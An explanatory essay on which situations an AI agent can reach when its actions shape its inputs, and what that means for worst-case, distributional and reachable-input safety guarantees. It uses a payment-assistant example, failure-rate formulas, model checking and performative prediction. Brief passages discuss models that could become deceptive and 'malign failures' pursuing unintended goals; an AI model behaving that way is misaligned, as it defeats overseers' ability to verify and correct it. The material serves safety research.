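# Which situations can an AI agent reach when its own actions shape what it sees?

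## What a safety guarantee must say about situations

A safety guarantee for an AI agent is a claim that the agent will not take certain actions in a stated range of situations. An AI agent is a program that works on a task by acting, observing the result and acting again. Most current agents run on a large language model (a neural network that continues text) connected to tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line.

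A safety guarantee must cover the situations an agent will meet once people use it, but an agent that works for days, reopens files it wrote earlier and sends messages that people answer partly determines what those situations are. A developer therefore cannot simply list the inputs first and test the agent on them afterwards. That approach nearly works for a program that sorts photographs, because the photographs come from outside the program.

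### An office assistant

Suppose an assistant agent at a small firm can read and send mail, edit files on a shared drive and submit payments through the firm's bank. An employee tells it to pay this month's supplier invoices. The firm's one absolute rule is that no money goes to an account that the finance manager has not approved.

An observation is anything that reaches the agent, such as the employee's instruction, the text of an invoice, or an error message from the bank. An action is anything the agent does. The history is everything the agent has observed and done up to a given moment. For a language-model agent, that means the contents of its context (the text the model can read when it produces its next output) and of any stored memory it can open.

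The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action *a* after each history *h*, written π(*a* | *h*). The model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the sampling settings (which control how random the choice is) determine the policy. We assume the weights stay fixed during deployment. The assistant may still act differently on Friday than on Monday, but only because its history has grown.

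The agent's environment includes the mail server, the bank, the suppliers and the finance manager. An environment model μ gives the probability μ(*o* | *h*, *a*) that observation *o* comes next after history *h* and action *a*. Any guarantee that relies on such a model holds only as far as the model is accurate.

A situation is a history together with the state of the world that produced it. The agent can respond only to the history, but whether its action does harm also depends on the state of the world. Suppose the assistant reads a message in the finance manager's name approving a new account, which either she or a thief with her password could have written. The policy gives the same probabilities in both cases because the text is the same, but the payment is correct if she wrote the message and breaks the firm's rule if the thief did.

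### Three forms of guarantee

In the notation of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), *x* is the input the agent has when it chooses an action, *y* is the action it takes, and *c*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if that action is a catastrophe. (Where two situations share a history, as with the forged approval, *x* has to stand for the situation rather than the input.) The paper assumes that people can evaluate *c* safely during training but that the check is too slow or too expensive to run on every action in use. Otherwise, a developer could check each action and block the catastrophic ones.

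A guarantee can then take one of these forms:

- *Worst-case:* *c*(*x*, *y*) = 0 for every possible input *x* and every action *y* the policy might take there.
- *Distributional:* if *x* comes from a distribution *D*, the probability that *c*(*x*, *y*) = 1 is at most some small number ε.
- *Reachable-input:* *c*(*x*, *y*) = 0 for every input *x* that can arise in use.

All of these guarantees assume that someone can recognise a catastrophic action on seeing it, which is itself a hard problem. In the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler follows the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in splitting alignment into two problems, judging a system's outputs and avoiding catastrophes. The guarantees listed here address the second.

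### Acceptable behaviour and the worst case

Christiano argued for worst-case guarantees in 2018 because a powerful system that fails catastrophically may quickly do irreversible damage. Good average performance on the training distribution is therefore not enough. The system must also never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs and even with small probability. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes several reasons for assuming that things will go as badly as possible, and objects that people conflate them. Christiano's reason is irreversibility, which applies even when no adversary chooses the inputs.

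Nobody can build a system that performs well on every input, so Christiano asks only that it behave acceptably on every input. An honest mistake counts as acceptable, and so does doing nothing of interest. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) adopts his two conditions on what counts as acceptable. First, developers can be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour on every input must not make a hard training problem much harder.

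It is acceptable for the office assistant to pay an invoice late, misread a total or ask the manager needless questions, but not to send money to an account it has reason to think she never approved. Christiano makes a related distinction between benign failures, in which a system performs poorly in a new situation, and malign failures, in which it goes on acting competently but toward a goal nobody intended. He thinks eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible.

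This makes the standard easier to meet, but guaranteeing acceptable behaviour does not rule out harm. An assistant that pays a thief because the forged approval was perfect has made an honest mistake and behaved acceptably in Christiano's sense, yet the firm has still lost the money. The firm's absolute rule is stricter than anything Christiano asks for. No assistant that ever makes payments could keep that rule on every possible input, since some inputs contain forgeries that nobody could detect from the text.

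Even the weaker standard is very demanding if it must hold for every possible input. These inputs include every string of text that fits in the context, even ten thousand consecutive messages from the finance manager, each contradicting the one before. One way to look for failures is adversarial training, in which a person or another model searches for inputs that make the system misbehave, and developers then train the system on those inputs. Christiano illustrates the weakness of this method by supposing that the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds to find. A year of searching would then reach about the 25th failure, and doubling the effort would find one more. The world outside the laboratory is far more complex than any training procedure, so failures that the search missed will occur there.

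A formal proof would avoid that problem, but proofs about large networks are extremely hard to produce, and someone must first state precisely what the proof should establish. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* reports that a worst-case safety guarantee is impossible in many reasonable settings for systems that first learn a reward function from data and then optimise it. It concludes that these results are weak evidence that basic alignment techniques are not yet mature enough for high-stakes use.

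### What an average leaves out

Ordinary testing provides distributional guarantees. A developer samples inputs, counts failures and reports a rate. A low rate may be enough in settings where no single action can be catastrophic, which Ziegler and colleagues call low-stakes. In high-stakes settings, however, a failure can be too rare to show up in testing and still common enough to happen in use.

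Hubinger works out a simple case. Suppose a model behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability *p* at every step, independently of every other step. It has come through *n* test steps without a failure and now faces *m* steps in deployment. If every value of *p* was equally likely beforehand, the clean record shifts belief towards values near 1, and the chance that all *m* deployment steps go well is the average of *p*^*m* under that updated belief, which comes to (*n* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 1). The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

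P(at least one failure in deployment) = *m* / (*m* + *n* + 1)

After 100,000 clean tests, 1,000 steps of use carry a risk of about 1%. But if ten thousand firms adopt the assistant and each copy takes a hundred actions a day, use reaches a million steps on the first day, and the risk rises to about 91%. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative, and a developer with good reason to expect rare failures could justify a lower figure, but the risk would still depend on *m*, the number of steps of use. A clean test record is reassuring only for a deployment much shorter than the testing, and successful products are used for far longer than they were tested.

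Ziegler and colleagues made an early attempt to reach very low failure rates. Their model had to add one sentence to a story without injuring anyone in it, and no environment responded to what it wrote. Filtering cut the rate of sentences with injuries from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, though the lower figure rests on two failing examples and is near the limit of what they could measure. Later work has turned to systems that act. Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI would require a proof that a system meets a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of its effects on the outside world. Other researchers have sketched safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given system is safe in a given setting. At least one of these sketches covers only low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes are tolerable and further training can correct them.

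Hubinger adds that an average-case guarantee no longer holds once the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution, and more testing does not remove this limitation.

### The inputs that can arise

A safety guarantee can cover the inputs that will or could turn up, a set narrower than every conceivable string but broader than a sample of typical ones. Such a guarantee can ignore the ten thousand contradictory messages but must cover the forged approval, even though forgeries are uncommon. These are the inputs a firm would want to know about before giving an agent its bank login.

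Hubinger reaches much the same requirement from one of his hard cases, a model that is not deceptive now but would become so if it had more time to think or learned more about its circumstances. An overseer has to verify that the model's behaviour would stay acceptable in every situation it could encounter during deployment, as well as checking its present behaviour.

He limits the requirement in the same way in his account of training. His proposed oversight procedure has to work only on the models that training might pass through, not on every possible model. It may fail on a badly misaligned model, provided that it prevents such a model from ever arising. This requirement is easier to meet, but it relies on the procedure having worked at every earlier step.

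"Can arise" also has several precise meanings, which differ in how improbable an input may be and whose actions count. They all share one difficulty with the distributional form.

### Where the agent enters the formula

Hubinger's quantity of interest is the probability that model *M* behaves unacceptably on an input *x*, given that *x* comes from the deployment distribution. In a footnote, he allows deployment to be a concrete set of inputs instead. Either way, *M* is part of the description of the failure but not of where *x* comes from. In the general formula P(failure | *x* drawn from *D*), *D* is likewise fixed before the agent receives *x* and acts.

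For an agent, *x* is a history, and half of a history consists of the agent's own actions. The probability that a particular history occurs is a product in which the environment and the policy take turns:

P(*h*) = μ(*o*₁) · π(*a*₁ | *o*₁) · μ(*o*₂ | *o*₁, *a*₁) · π(*a*₂ | *o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂) · …

Every second factor belongs to the policy, so changing the policy changes *D*.

Suppose an invoice arrives without bank details. The assistant can search the shared drive for them or write to the supplier to ask. An intruder with access to the supplier's mail will answer 2% of such questions with his own account number. If the assistant's policy is to write to the supplier in 10% of these cases, it will receive a forged reply in 0.2% of them. If it writes in 90%, it will receive one in 1.8%. If it never writes, it will never receive one. The policy therefore affects both which inputs can arise and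 how often they do, even though the suppliers, the intruder and the bank stay the same.

A fair reply is to run the finished agent in its real environment and let *D* be the distribution of whatever occurs. If the weights are fixed and the environment is stable, *D* is well defined. Whole runs sampled from it can be independent of one another, but steps within a run cannot, because the input at step 50 contains the 49 steps before it. The *n* in Hubinger's formula therefore has to count complete runs, so a run that lasts a week yields one data point. The test environment also has to respond to the agent as the real world would. If the developer finds a failure and retrains the agent to remove it, the old sample describes the policy before retraining, so it can't be used as a sample of the new policy's behavior.

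How much this matters depends on how long agents work unaided. In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026). The figure comes from METR, a research group that tests AI agents, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks longer measurements as unreliable with its current tasks. The hours measure a task's difficulty for humans, and agents usually finish several times faster. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) disputes how well the benchmark figures apply to real work, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google on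 which agents manage much shorter tasks.

Whether each part of a task depends on earlier parts matters more here than how many hours the task takes. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The mathematics problems could come from a fixed *D*, but in debugging the next problem depends on the last repair.

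An agent also affects its inputs deliberately. It chooses what to read next when it opens a file, and if it writes itself a page of notes and opens it the next morning, it receives an input that no sample of the firm's documents would have contained. An input's rarity in such a sample is therefore no evidence that the agent will not meet it.

This makes the developer's task circular. To list the inputs that can arise, she has to know what the agent will do, which is what she is trying to find out. For example, she might exclude forged bank details because the assistant never asks suppliers for bank details by mail, but she would first have to show that this holds on every input where the assistant might ask.

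## What "reachable" can mean

A developer who wants to list the inputs that can arise has at least five sets to choose from. She can write down the largest without knowing anything about the agent, but each smaller set requires her to know more about the world or the agent.

Extending the invoice example shows how much the sets differ in size. Suppose ten invoices have arrived without bank details, and the office assistant handles one per turn. On each turn it searches the shared drive, writes to the supplier or asks the finance manager. Whichever it chooses, the reply can contain either the missing details or nothing useful. Each turn therefore adds one of 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of action and reply to the history. The opening instruction never varies, so it doesn't affect the count, and after ten turns there are 6^10 = 60,466,176 possible histories.

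### Five sets of histories

The probability of a history *h* is P(*h*) = μ(*h*) · π(*h*), where μ(*h*) is the product of the environment's factors and π(*h*) is the product of the policy's factors. The five sets are as follows.

| Name | Histories in the set | Notation | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel set | Any string the input channel can carry | Σ^≤*K* | about 95 trillion |
| World set | Any history the world allows for some sequence of actions | {*h* : μ(*h*) > 0} | 60,466,176 |
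| Class set | Any history the world allows for some policy in a stated class Π | {*h* : μ(*h*) · π(*h*) > 0 for some π in Π} | 1,048,576 |
| Policy set | Any history this policy produces with positive probability | {*h* : μ(*h*) · π(*h*) > 0} | 1,024 |
| Likely set | Any history this policy produces with probability above δ | {*h* : μ(*h*) · π(*h*) > δ} | 11 |

Each set contains the one below it, provided that the policy belongs to Π and its histories fit in the context.

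In the channel set, Σ is the model's vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words) and *K* is the number of tokens its context can hold. The example has five symbols, three for actions and two for replies, so a ten-turn history with 20 places has 5^20 possible strings. Most of these strings are nonsense, such as twenty replies in a row. The numbers are far larger for real models. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) counts about 10^9632 pairs of a context and a possible next token for GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained on about 5 × 10^11 tokens. A worst-case guarantee has to cover the whole channel set.

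The world set leaves out strings that no run could produce, whatever the agent did. For example, if the bank never confirms a payment that nobody submitted, a string containing such a confirmation would fall outside the set. To decide which strings to exclude, a developer needs an environment model but no knowledge of the policy.

The class set depends on which policies the developer is willing to consider. If she considers all of them, the class set is the same as the world set. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) points out that any sequence of actions is itself a simple policy, which takes the first action on turn one, the second on turn two, and so on regardless of the replies. A class is therefore useful only if it excludes some policies. The 1,048,576 histories in the table come from the class of policies that never write to a supplier, which leaves two actions and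 two replies per turn, or 4^10 histories. Other classes include the policies that a given training procedure might produce and the policies that have been safe so far.

For the policy set, suppose the assistant starts by searching the drive. If the last reply contained the details, it searches again for the next invoice. Otherwise, it asks the manager. This policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action after the same history. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls a history consistent with a deterministic policy if every action in it is the one the policy would have taken at that point. Only the replies can vary, so this policy reaches 2^10 = 1,024 histories, or one in 59,049 of those the world allows.

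*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines the same set for any kind of policy and calls its members "realizable histories". It also defines the realizable continuations of a history so far. After three invoices, for instance, the assistant has 2^7 = 128 possible continuations, and an overseer who steps in then needs to consider only those.

The likely set depends on the actual probabilities of the replies. If each reply contains the details with probability 0.9, the history in which all ten succeed has probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. Each of the ten histories with exactly one failure has probability about 3.9%, and every other history has probability below 1%. With δ = 1%, the likely set therefore has 11 members.

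Because a situation also includes the state of the world, there can be more reachable situations than reachable histories.

### Why reachability needs both a policy and an environment

Suppose the developer changes the assistant so that it asks the manager about the first invoice instead of searching. Every new history therefore begins with a question, so the old and new policies have no history in common, and the change replaces all 1,024 histories with 1,024 others. Changing a single decision on a later turn *t* replaces only 2^(11 − *t*) histories, which is two on the last turn.

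Reachability depends just as much on the environment. If the shared drive were complete, every search would succeed, and the original policy would search ten times and reach exactly one history. We can therefore say whether a history is reachable only after specifying an environment and a policy, or at least a class of policies.

This is why old test results may not apply to a retrained agent. Ten turns allow 3^1023 deterministic ways of behaving, roughly 10^488, and each has its own policy set. An agent that handles the fourth invoice correctly after a search may well handle it correctly after a question too, in which case the old tests would still be informative. But that depends on how the model generalises, which counting histories can't show. A developer can avoid the problem by treating histories as the same when they lead to the same state of the task, but then she has to show that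 the agent treats them as the same too.

### What sampling does to the policy set

The policy set in the example is small only because the policy is deterministic. Language models usually choose by sampling. The model gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities above zero. Any action the model can spell out in tokens therefore has some probability, however small, after any history.

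Once all three actions have positive probability on every turn, π(*h*) is positive for every history, and the policy set grows from 1,024 histories back to 60,466,176, making it equal to the world set. An assistant that writes to the supplier on nearly every turn has the same policy set as one that does so once in a billion turns, so a developer can't use the set to tell them apart.

The result is stronger for a language model that generates text without outside replies. Zekri and colleagues treat such a model as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The states are the possible contexts. When the context is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one, so after *K* more tokens nothing of the old context remains. The model can therefore get from any full context to any other with positive probability, and the policy set includes every full-length string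 in the channel set. An agent's context also contains replies that the agent did not write, so its policy set grows only as far as the world set.

Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens even likelier, but it does not shrink the set of reachable contexts. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model with two tokens and a context of three. It settled into its long-run pattern after about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1, but had not settled after a million at temperature 0.2. Every context had positive probability at every temperature, but at low temperature the rare ones could take extremely long to appear.

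A model's output can vary in practice even at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports this for commercial interfaces to language models. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on agents. They collected 60,000 runs in which three models, each connected to two different sets of tools, tried to fix real software faults. At temperature 0, one agent attempted the same 500 tasks ten times and solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of them each time. The causes include rounding in the hardware, the way servers group requests together, and variation in the tools. Across the experiment, runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

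Rounding errors can only swap tokens whose scores are almost tied, so they don't make all 60 million histories reachable again. But they do make the policy set at temperature 0 larger than it would be under a single deterministic policy. How much larger depends on the servers as well as the weights.

The extra histories can carry a lot of probability even when a test shows no errors. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) examines a small model that lists the manufacturing steps for a part. One version scored 100% on its test set, where it always chose the most probable token, but it gave more than 9% of its probability to outputs that this method never produces. Sampling from such a model would produce those outputs regularly.

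### Thresholds

One response is to ignore sufficiently improbable states, which is routine in research on how agents should explore an unfamiliar environment. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts a state as significant only if some policy reaches it with probability above δ, and *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) applies a similar test to one policy at a time. Rare states can be ignored in this research because even a large error about one hardly changes the average reward. This reasoning does not apply to catastrophes, where a rare state may be the only one that matters.

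Applying a threshold to each history separately can also exclude many histories whose combined probability is well above the threshold. In the invoice example, the 11 likely histories have a combined probability of about 74%. Each of the other 1,013 falls below the 1% threshold, but one of them occurs in about 26% of runs. Longer runs make this worse, because every extra turn divides the probability among more histories. With 44 invoices, even the most probable history has a probability below 1%, so the likely set is empty even though one of the histories must occur.

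A developer can avoid this by tracking the total probability she discards. Spieker and colleagues build a tree of possible outputs from their model, following only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5% and abandoning any path whose total probability falls below 1 in 10,000. They assign the discarded probability to a separate end state, much as *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) does. The true probability that a finished output has some property then lies between the probability found in the tree and that figure plus the discarded total. If the tree contains no violation, the model may still produce one with any probability up to the discarded total.

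This works well for short outputs, and Spieker and colleagues stop at 20 tokens by default. If a cut-off removed half a percent of the remaining probability at every step, the tree would still hold about 90% of the probability after 20 steps but less than 1% after 1,000, and the upper bound would then be almost useless.

*Of Cores* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2019) applies the threshold to a whole set of states instead. An ε-core is a set that the system leaves with probability below ε, whichever policy it follows. The ordinary set of reachable states is the special case in which the probability of leaving is zero. Because the bound holds for every policy, a developer can use a core without knowing what the agent will do.

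A system can have several smallest cores, because it may be safe to leave out either of two rare states but not both. The threshold therefore doesn't determine which situations to ignore, and someone has to choose. Finding a core of a given size is also NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Křetínský and Meggendorfer instead use guided sampling, which finds small cores but not necessarily the smallest.

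### Rare events over long use

Any fixed threshold becomes less useful the longer the agent runs. If an event has probability *p* on each step, independently of the others, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a million, the chance that the event has happened at least once is 0.1% after a thousand steps, 63% after a million and 99.995% after ten million. The ten thousand firms imagined earlier would reach ten million steps on the tenth day, so by then the event would almost certainly have happened in at least one of them.

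Křetínský and Meggendorfer illustrate the same problem with an aeroplane whose computer has a dangerous memory error with probability 10^−10 per flight. For a single flight and ε = 10^−6, a core can leave out the error and the whole recovery procedure. If the plane keeps flying, the chance of an error exceeds ε after about 10,000 flights and eventually approaches 1. If recovery sometimes fails, the plane eventually crashes with probability 1 under every policy. Over unlimited time, a pilot who crashes on purpose then does no worse than one who flies as well as possible, so a guarantee about unlimited use can fail to distinguish careful agents from reckless ones.

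Křetínský and Meggendorfer respond by fixing the number of steps. They define an *n*-step core as a set that the system leaves within *n* steps with probability below ε. They also compute how quickly the chance of leaving grows as the run continues past *n*. For an AI agent, a threshold should therefore be stated with the amount of use it covers. A firm that accepts a 1% chance of a catastrophe over ten million steps needs the probability per step to be about one in a billion. Under Hubinger's formula for clean test records, showing this by testing alone would take about a billion steps without a failure.

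The steps in an agent's run are not independent, but the argument doesn't need them to be. If the event has a chance of at least *p* on every step, whatever has happened before, the chance of avoiding it for *n* steps is still at most (1 − *p*)^*n*. The conclusion fails only if the chance drops as the run goes on. For example, if it started at one in a million and halved at every step, the chance of the event ever happening would be at most two in a million. A developer who wants to rely on this needs a reason for the chance to keep falling, such as an enforced limit on what the agent can do.

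*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version of the formula for chat models, in which each query *i* has its own probability *p*ᵢ of producing a bad output. The chance of at least one bad output in *n* queries is then 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). The paper contrasts test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployed models that answer billions a day. Its forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which is a reasonable starting point for separate questions from separate users, but not for the steps of an agent's run.

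### Building only the states a policy reaches

For very small tasks, a computer can work out exactly which states a language-model agent reaches. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this with model checking, a family of methods that explore a mathematical model of a system to check whether it meets a stated requirement.

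The user describes the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state after each action. One program turns the current state into a written prompt for the language model, and another reads an action from the answer. If the answer contains no valid action, the second program uses a default or reports an error. The tool starts in the initial state, queries the language model for an action, and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. Because each state now has a known action, the result is an ordinary Markov chain, and the model checker Storm computes the probability that the agent ever reaches a harmful state.

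The researchers fix the random seed so the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The policy is also memoryless, meaning the prompt describes only the current state, not how the agent got there.

They tested five small open models, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice. It moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. In Taxi, it must not run out of fuel, and in Stock Market, it trades shares and must not go bankrupt. They compared the results with those of policies that had learned each task by trial and error.

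| Harmful event | States reached by the language models | Probability of the event | Trained policy: states | Trained policy: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: running out of fuel | 6 for one model, 11 for four | 0 for two models, 1 for three | 252 | 0 |
| Frozen Lake: falling into the water | 17 for four models, 4 for one | 0.96 to 0.98 for the four, 0 for the one | 14 | 0.18 |
| Stock Market: going bankrupt | 48, 48, 94 and 691; one model ran out of time | 0 for three models, 0.15 for the one with 691 states | 130 | 0 |

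Most of the language models did badly on Frozen Lake. Mistral 7B was the only one that never fell into a hole, but it did not solve the task either. It reached only four states, and even the shortest route from the start to the goal passes through seven cells. Its four states and ten transitions match those of an agent that always tries to go up and slides back and forth along the top row. A small policy set can simply mean that the agent does very little.

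The Taxi results need similar care. The prompt told the language models to reach a petrol station and gave them only their position and fuel level, while the trained policy had learned to carry passengers. These different jobs partly explain the gap between 11 states and 252. The results show that the method works on tasks of this size, which was the researchers' main aim, but they are poor evidence of how safe language-model agents are in general.

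Querying the model for actions takes most of the computing time. On Frozen Lake, four of the models needed 14 seconds or less, but a small DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before answering took more than four hours. It did not finish Stock Market within the five-hour limit.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) applies the same kind of check to small networks whose weights a language model writes directly. In one run, the language model edited a network to agree more closely with a list of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the edited network no longer met its safety requirement. The model checker detected this because it rebuilt the set of reachable states after the edit. The earlier verification result and the higher agreement would not have revealed the failure. After one further round of changes, the network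 met the requirement again.

### What the memoryless method leaves out

An office assistant can reach far more histories because it remembers what it has done. If its action could depend only on the latest reply, there would be 27 deterministic policies for the invoice task, and together they would reach 27,576 of the 60,466,176 histories. A sensible assistant with a memory might search again after the first empty reply and ask the manager after the second, but none of these 27 policies could do so, because each takes the same action after every empty reply.

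If the agent has memory, two routes to the same state must be treated separately, because the agent may act differently after each. *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* (2017) describes the resulting model, which has infinitely many states because each state is a whole path. Ten moves on Frozen Lake can produce up to 3^10 = 59,049 different paths under a single deterministic policy, while the memoryless check had to build only 17 states.

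One remedy is to give the agent a finite memory and check every combination of task state and memory content. This would work in principle for a language model, because its context is finite. But every possible context would then count as a separate memory content, so the developer would again have to check a set as large as the channel set.

Memory does not matter for every question. Gross notes that, for requirements about reaching or avoiding certain states, some memoryless deterministic policy attains the highest probability that any policy can. A model checker can therefore bound what any agent, even one with a long memory, could do in a known environment. On Frozen Lake, however, the bound on the probability of falling into a hole is 1, because an agent that keeps heading for the holes will fall in. A useful result has to concern the particular agent, so it has to account for that agent's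 memory.

The method also takes the environment model as given. This is harmless for Frozen Lake, where the rules of the game define the environment. For the office assistant, someone would have to list every message a supplier might send and estimate how likely each one is. Getting a probability wrong is less serious than leaving a message out. If the chance of a forged reply is really 5% and the model uses 2%, the computed risk will be wrong, but the forgery is still in the policy set and the tool will query the agent for its next action. If nobody thought of an intruder in the supplier's mail, the forgery has probability zero. The tool then never builds the states that follow it, and an assistant that would pay the intruder passes the check.

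## How deploying a system changes the inputs it receives

People change their behaviour once a system is in use, so a firm's past records may not give a developer the right probabilities for her environment model. If suppliers learn that the office assistant pays small invoices within the hour and holds large ones for a week, some will split their large invoices. The firm's old mail contains few split invoices, so even a perfect sample of it would give the wrong probabilities.

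Most theory about this effect concerns models that make predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher payments make default more likely.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) contrasts two hospital models whose predictions can change patients' outcomes. When the first predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. When the second predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, the hospital provides follow-up care that prevents the return, which makes the model look less accurate.

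Deploying a system can change what an input indicates as well as which inputs arrive. Suppose thieves learn that the office assistant acts on messages sent in the finance manager's name. A larger share of those messages will then be forgeries, so the assistant will more often be in a dangerous situation when it sees a familiar history.

### The distribution map

Write θ for a model's parameters, which for a neural network are its weights. The distribution map *D*(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. If ℓ(*z*; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a data point *z*, then its performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

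PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

The parameters θ appear twice in this formula. Ordinary training adjusts the θ in the loss but treats the data as fixed. Hubinger's probability of failure in deployment also treats the data as fixed.

People respond to what a model does, regardless of its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data distribution that results from deployment as a function of the model's predictions instead of its parameters. For an agent, the natural counterpart to these predictions is its policy.

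*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the basic theory, the environment responds to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. The same model must therefore produce the same distribution whenever it is deployed.

### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all the available models, where a model's performative risk is its loss on the data that its own deployment produces.

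Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a model that forecasts coin tosses. Each coin carries a plus or a minus sign, and the forecast slightly shifts the coin's chance of landing heads. Suppose that after a neutral forecast of 50%, plus coins land heads 70% of the time and minus coins 30%. Each percentage point the forecast moves from 50% shifts the chance of heads by a fifth of a point in the same direction.

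| Model | Forecast of heads for a plus coin | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data from before deployment | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecast is exactly right. The optimal model's forecast is exaggerated by almost seven percentage points, but it has the lowest error because the exaggeration makes the coin less random. Minimising performative risk can therefore favour a model that makes the world easier to predict, even if its forecasts are less accurate.

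Stability is also easier to check than optimality. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, a developer can confirm that a model is stable by looking only at the data it produces, but confirming that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model, each judged on the data that model would produce. In general, neither property implies the other.

Accurate forecasts do not guarantee low risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can have the highest possible performative risk even when its forecasts match the outcomes they bring about in every subgroup of cases. Stability also cannot rule out rare catastrophes, because it depends on the average loss.

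### When repeated retraining settles

Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining. Repeated risk minimisation is an idealised version of this practice. The developer deploys a model, collects the data it produces, finds the model with the lowest loss on those data, deploys that one, and starts again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the process converges to a single stable model if

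ε < γ / β

The three quantities are as follows.

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If the parameters move by a distance *m*, the data distribution moves by at most ε*m*. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
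- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or its minimum curvature. When γ is high, the loss rises steeply on every side of the best model, so new data cannot move that model far.

The condition comes from tracing how a change in the model affects the data, and how that affects the next model. If the model changes by *m*, the data change by at most ε*m*, and the best model for the data then changes by at most (β/γ) · ε*m*. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was.

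No weaker bound on ε would guarantee that retraining settles for every loss and every distribution map, although a particular system may settle without meeting this bound. In a simulation based on credit records for 18,357 people, Perdomo and colleagues let loan applicants adjust three of their ten recorded features in response to the bank's model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the response was weak (small ε) and failed to settle when it was strong (large ε). Only one of the values they tried, ε = 0.01, met the bound, so the theory did not guarantee that retraining would settle for the others.

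Retraining can fail to settle when outcomes respond abruptly to the model's forecast. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half, and 1 if it is lower. A forecast of 1 produces the outcome 0, so retraining changes the forecast to 0, which produces the outcome 1. The forecasts alternate forever, and no stable model exists. The outcomes are still always 0 or 1, so a process can fail to settle even while its inputs stay within narrow bounds.

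### Feedback when the weights stay fixed

Retraining is not necessary for feedback to occur. Suppose the office assistant answers every message on the day it arrives. One new message comes from outside each day, and each reply the assistant sends draws an average of *a* further messages the next day. The assistant sends as many replies as it receives messages, so if *x*ₜ is the average number of messages on day *t*,

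*x*ₜ₊₁ = 1 + *a* · *x*ₜ

Starting from an empty inbox on day 0, the averages are:

| Day | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 10 | just under 2 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | just under 2 | 20 | 187 |

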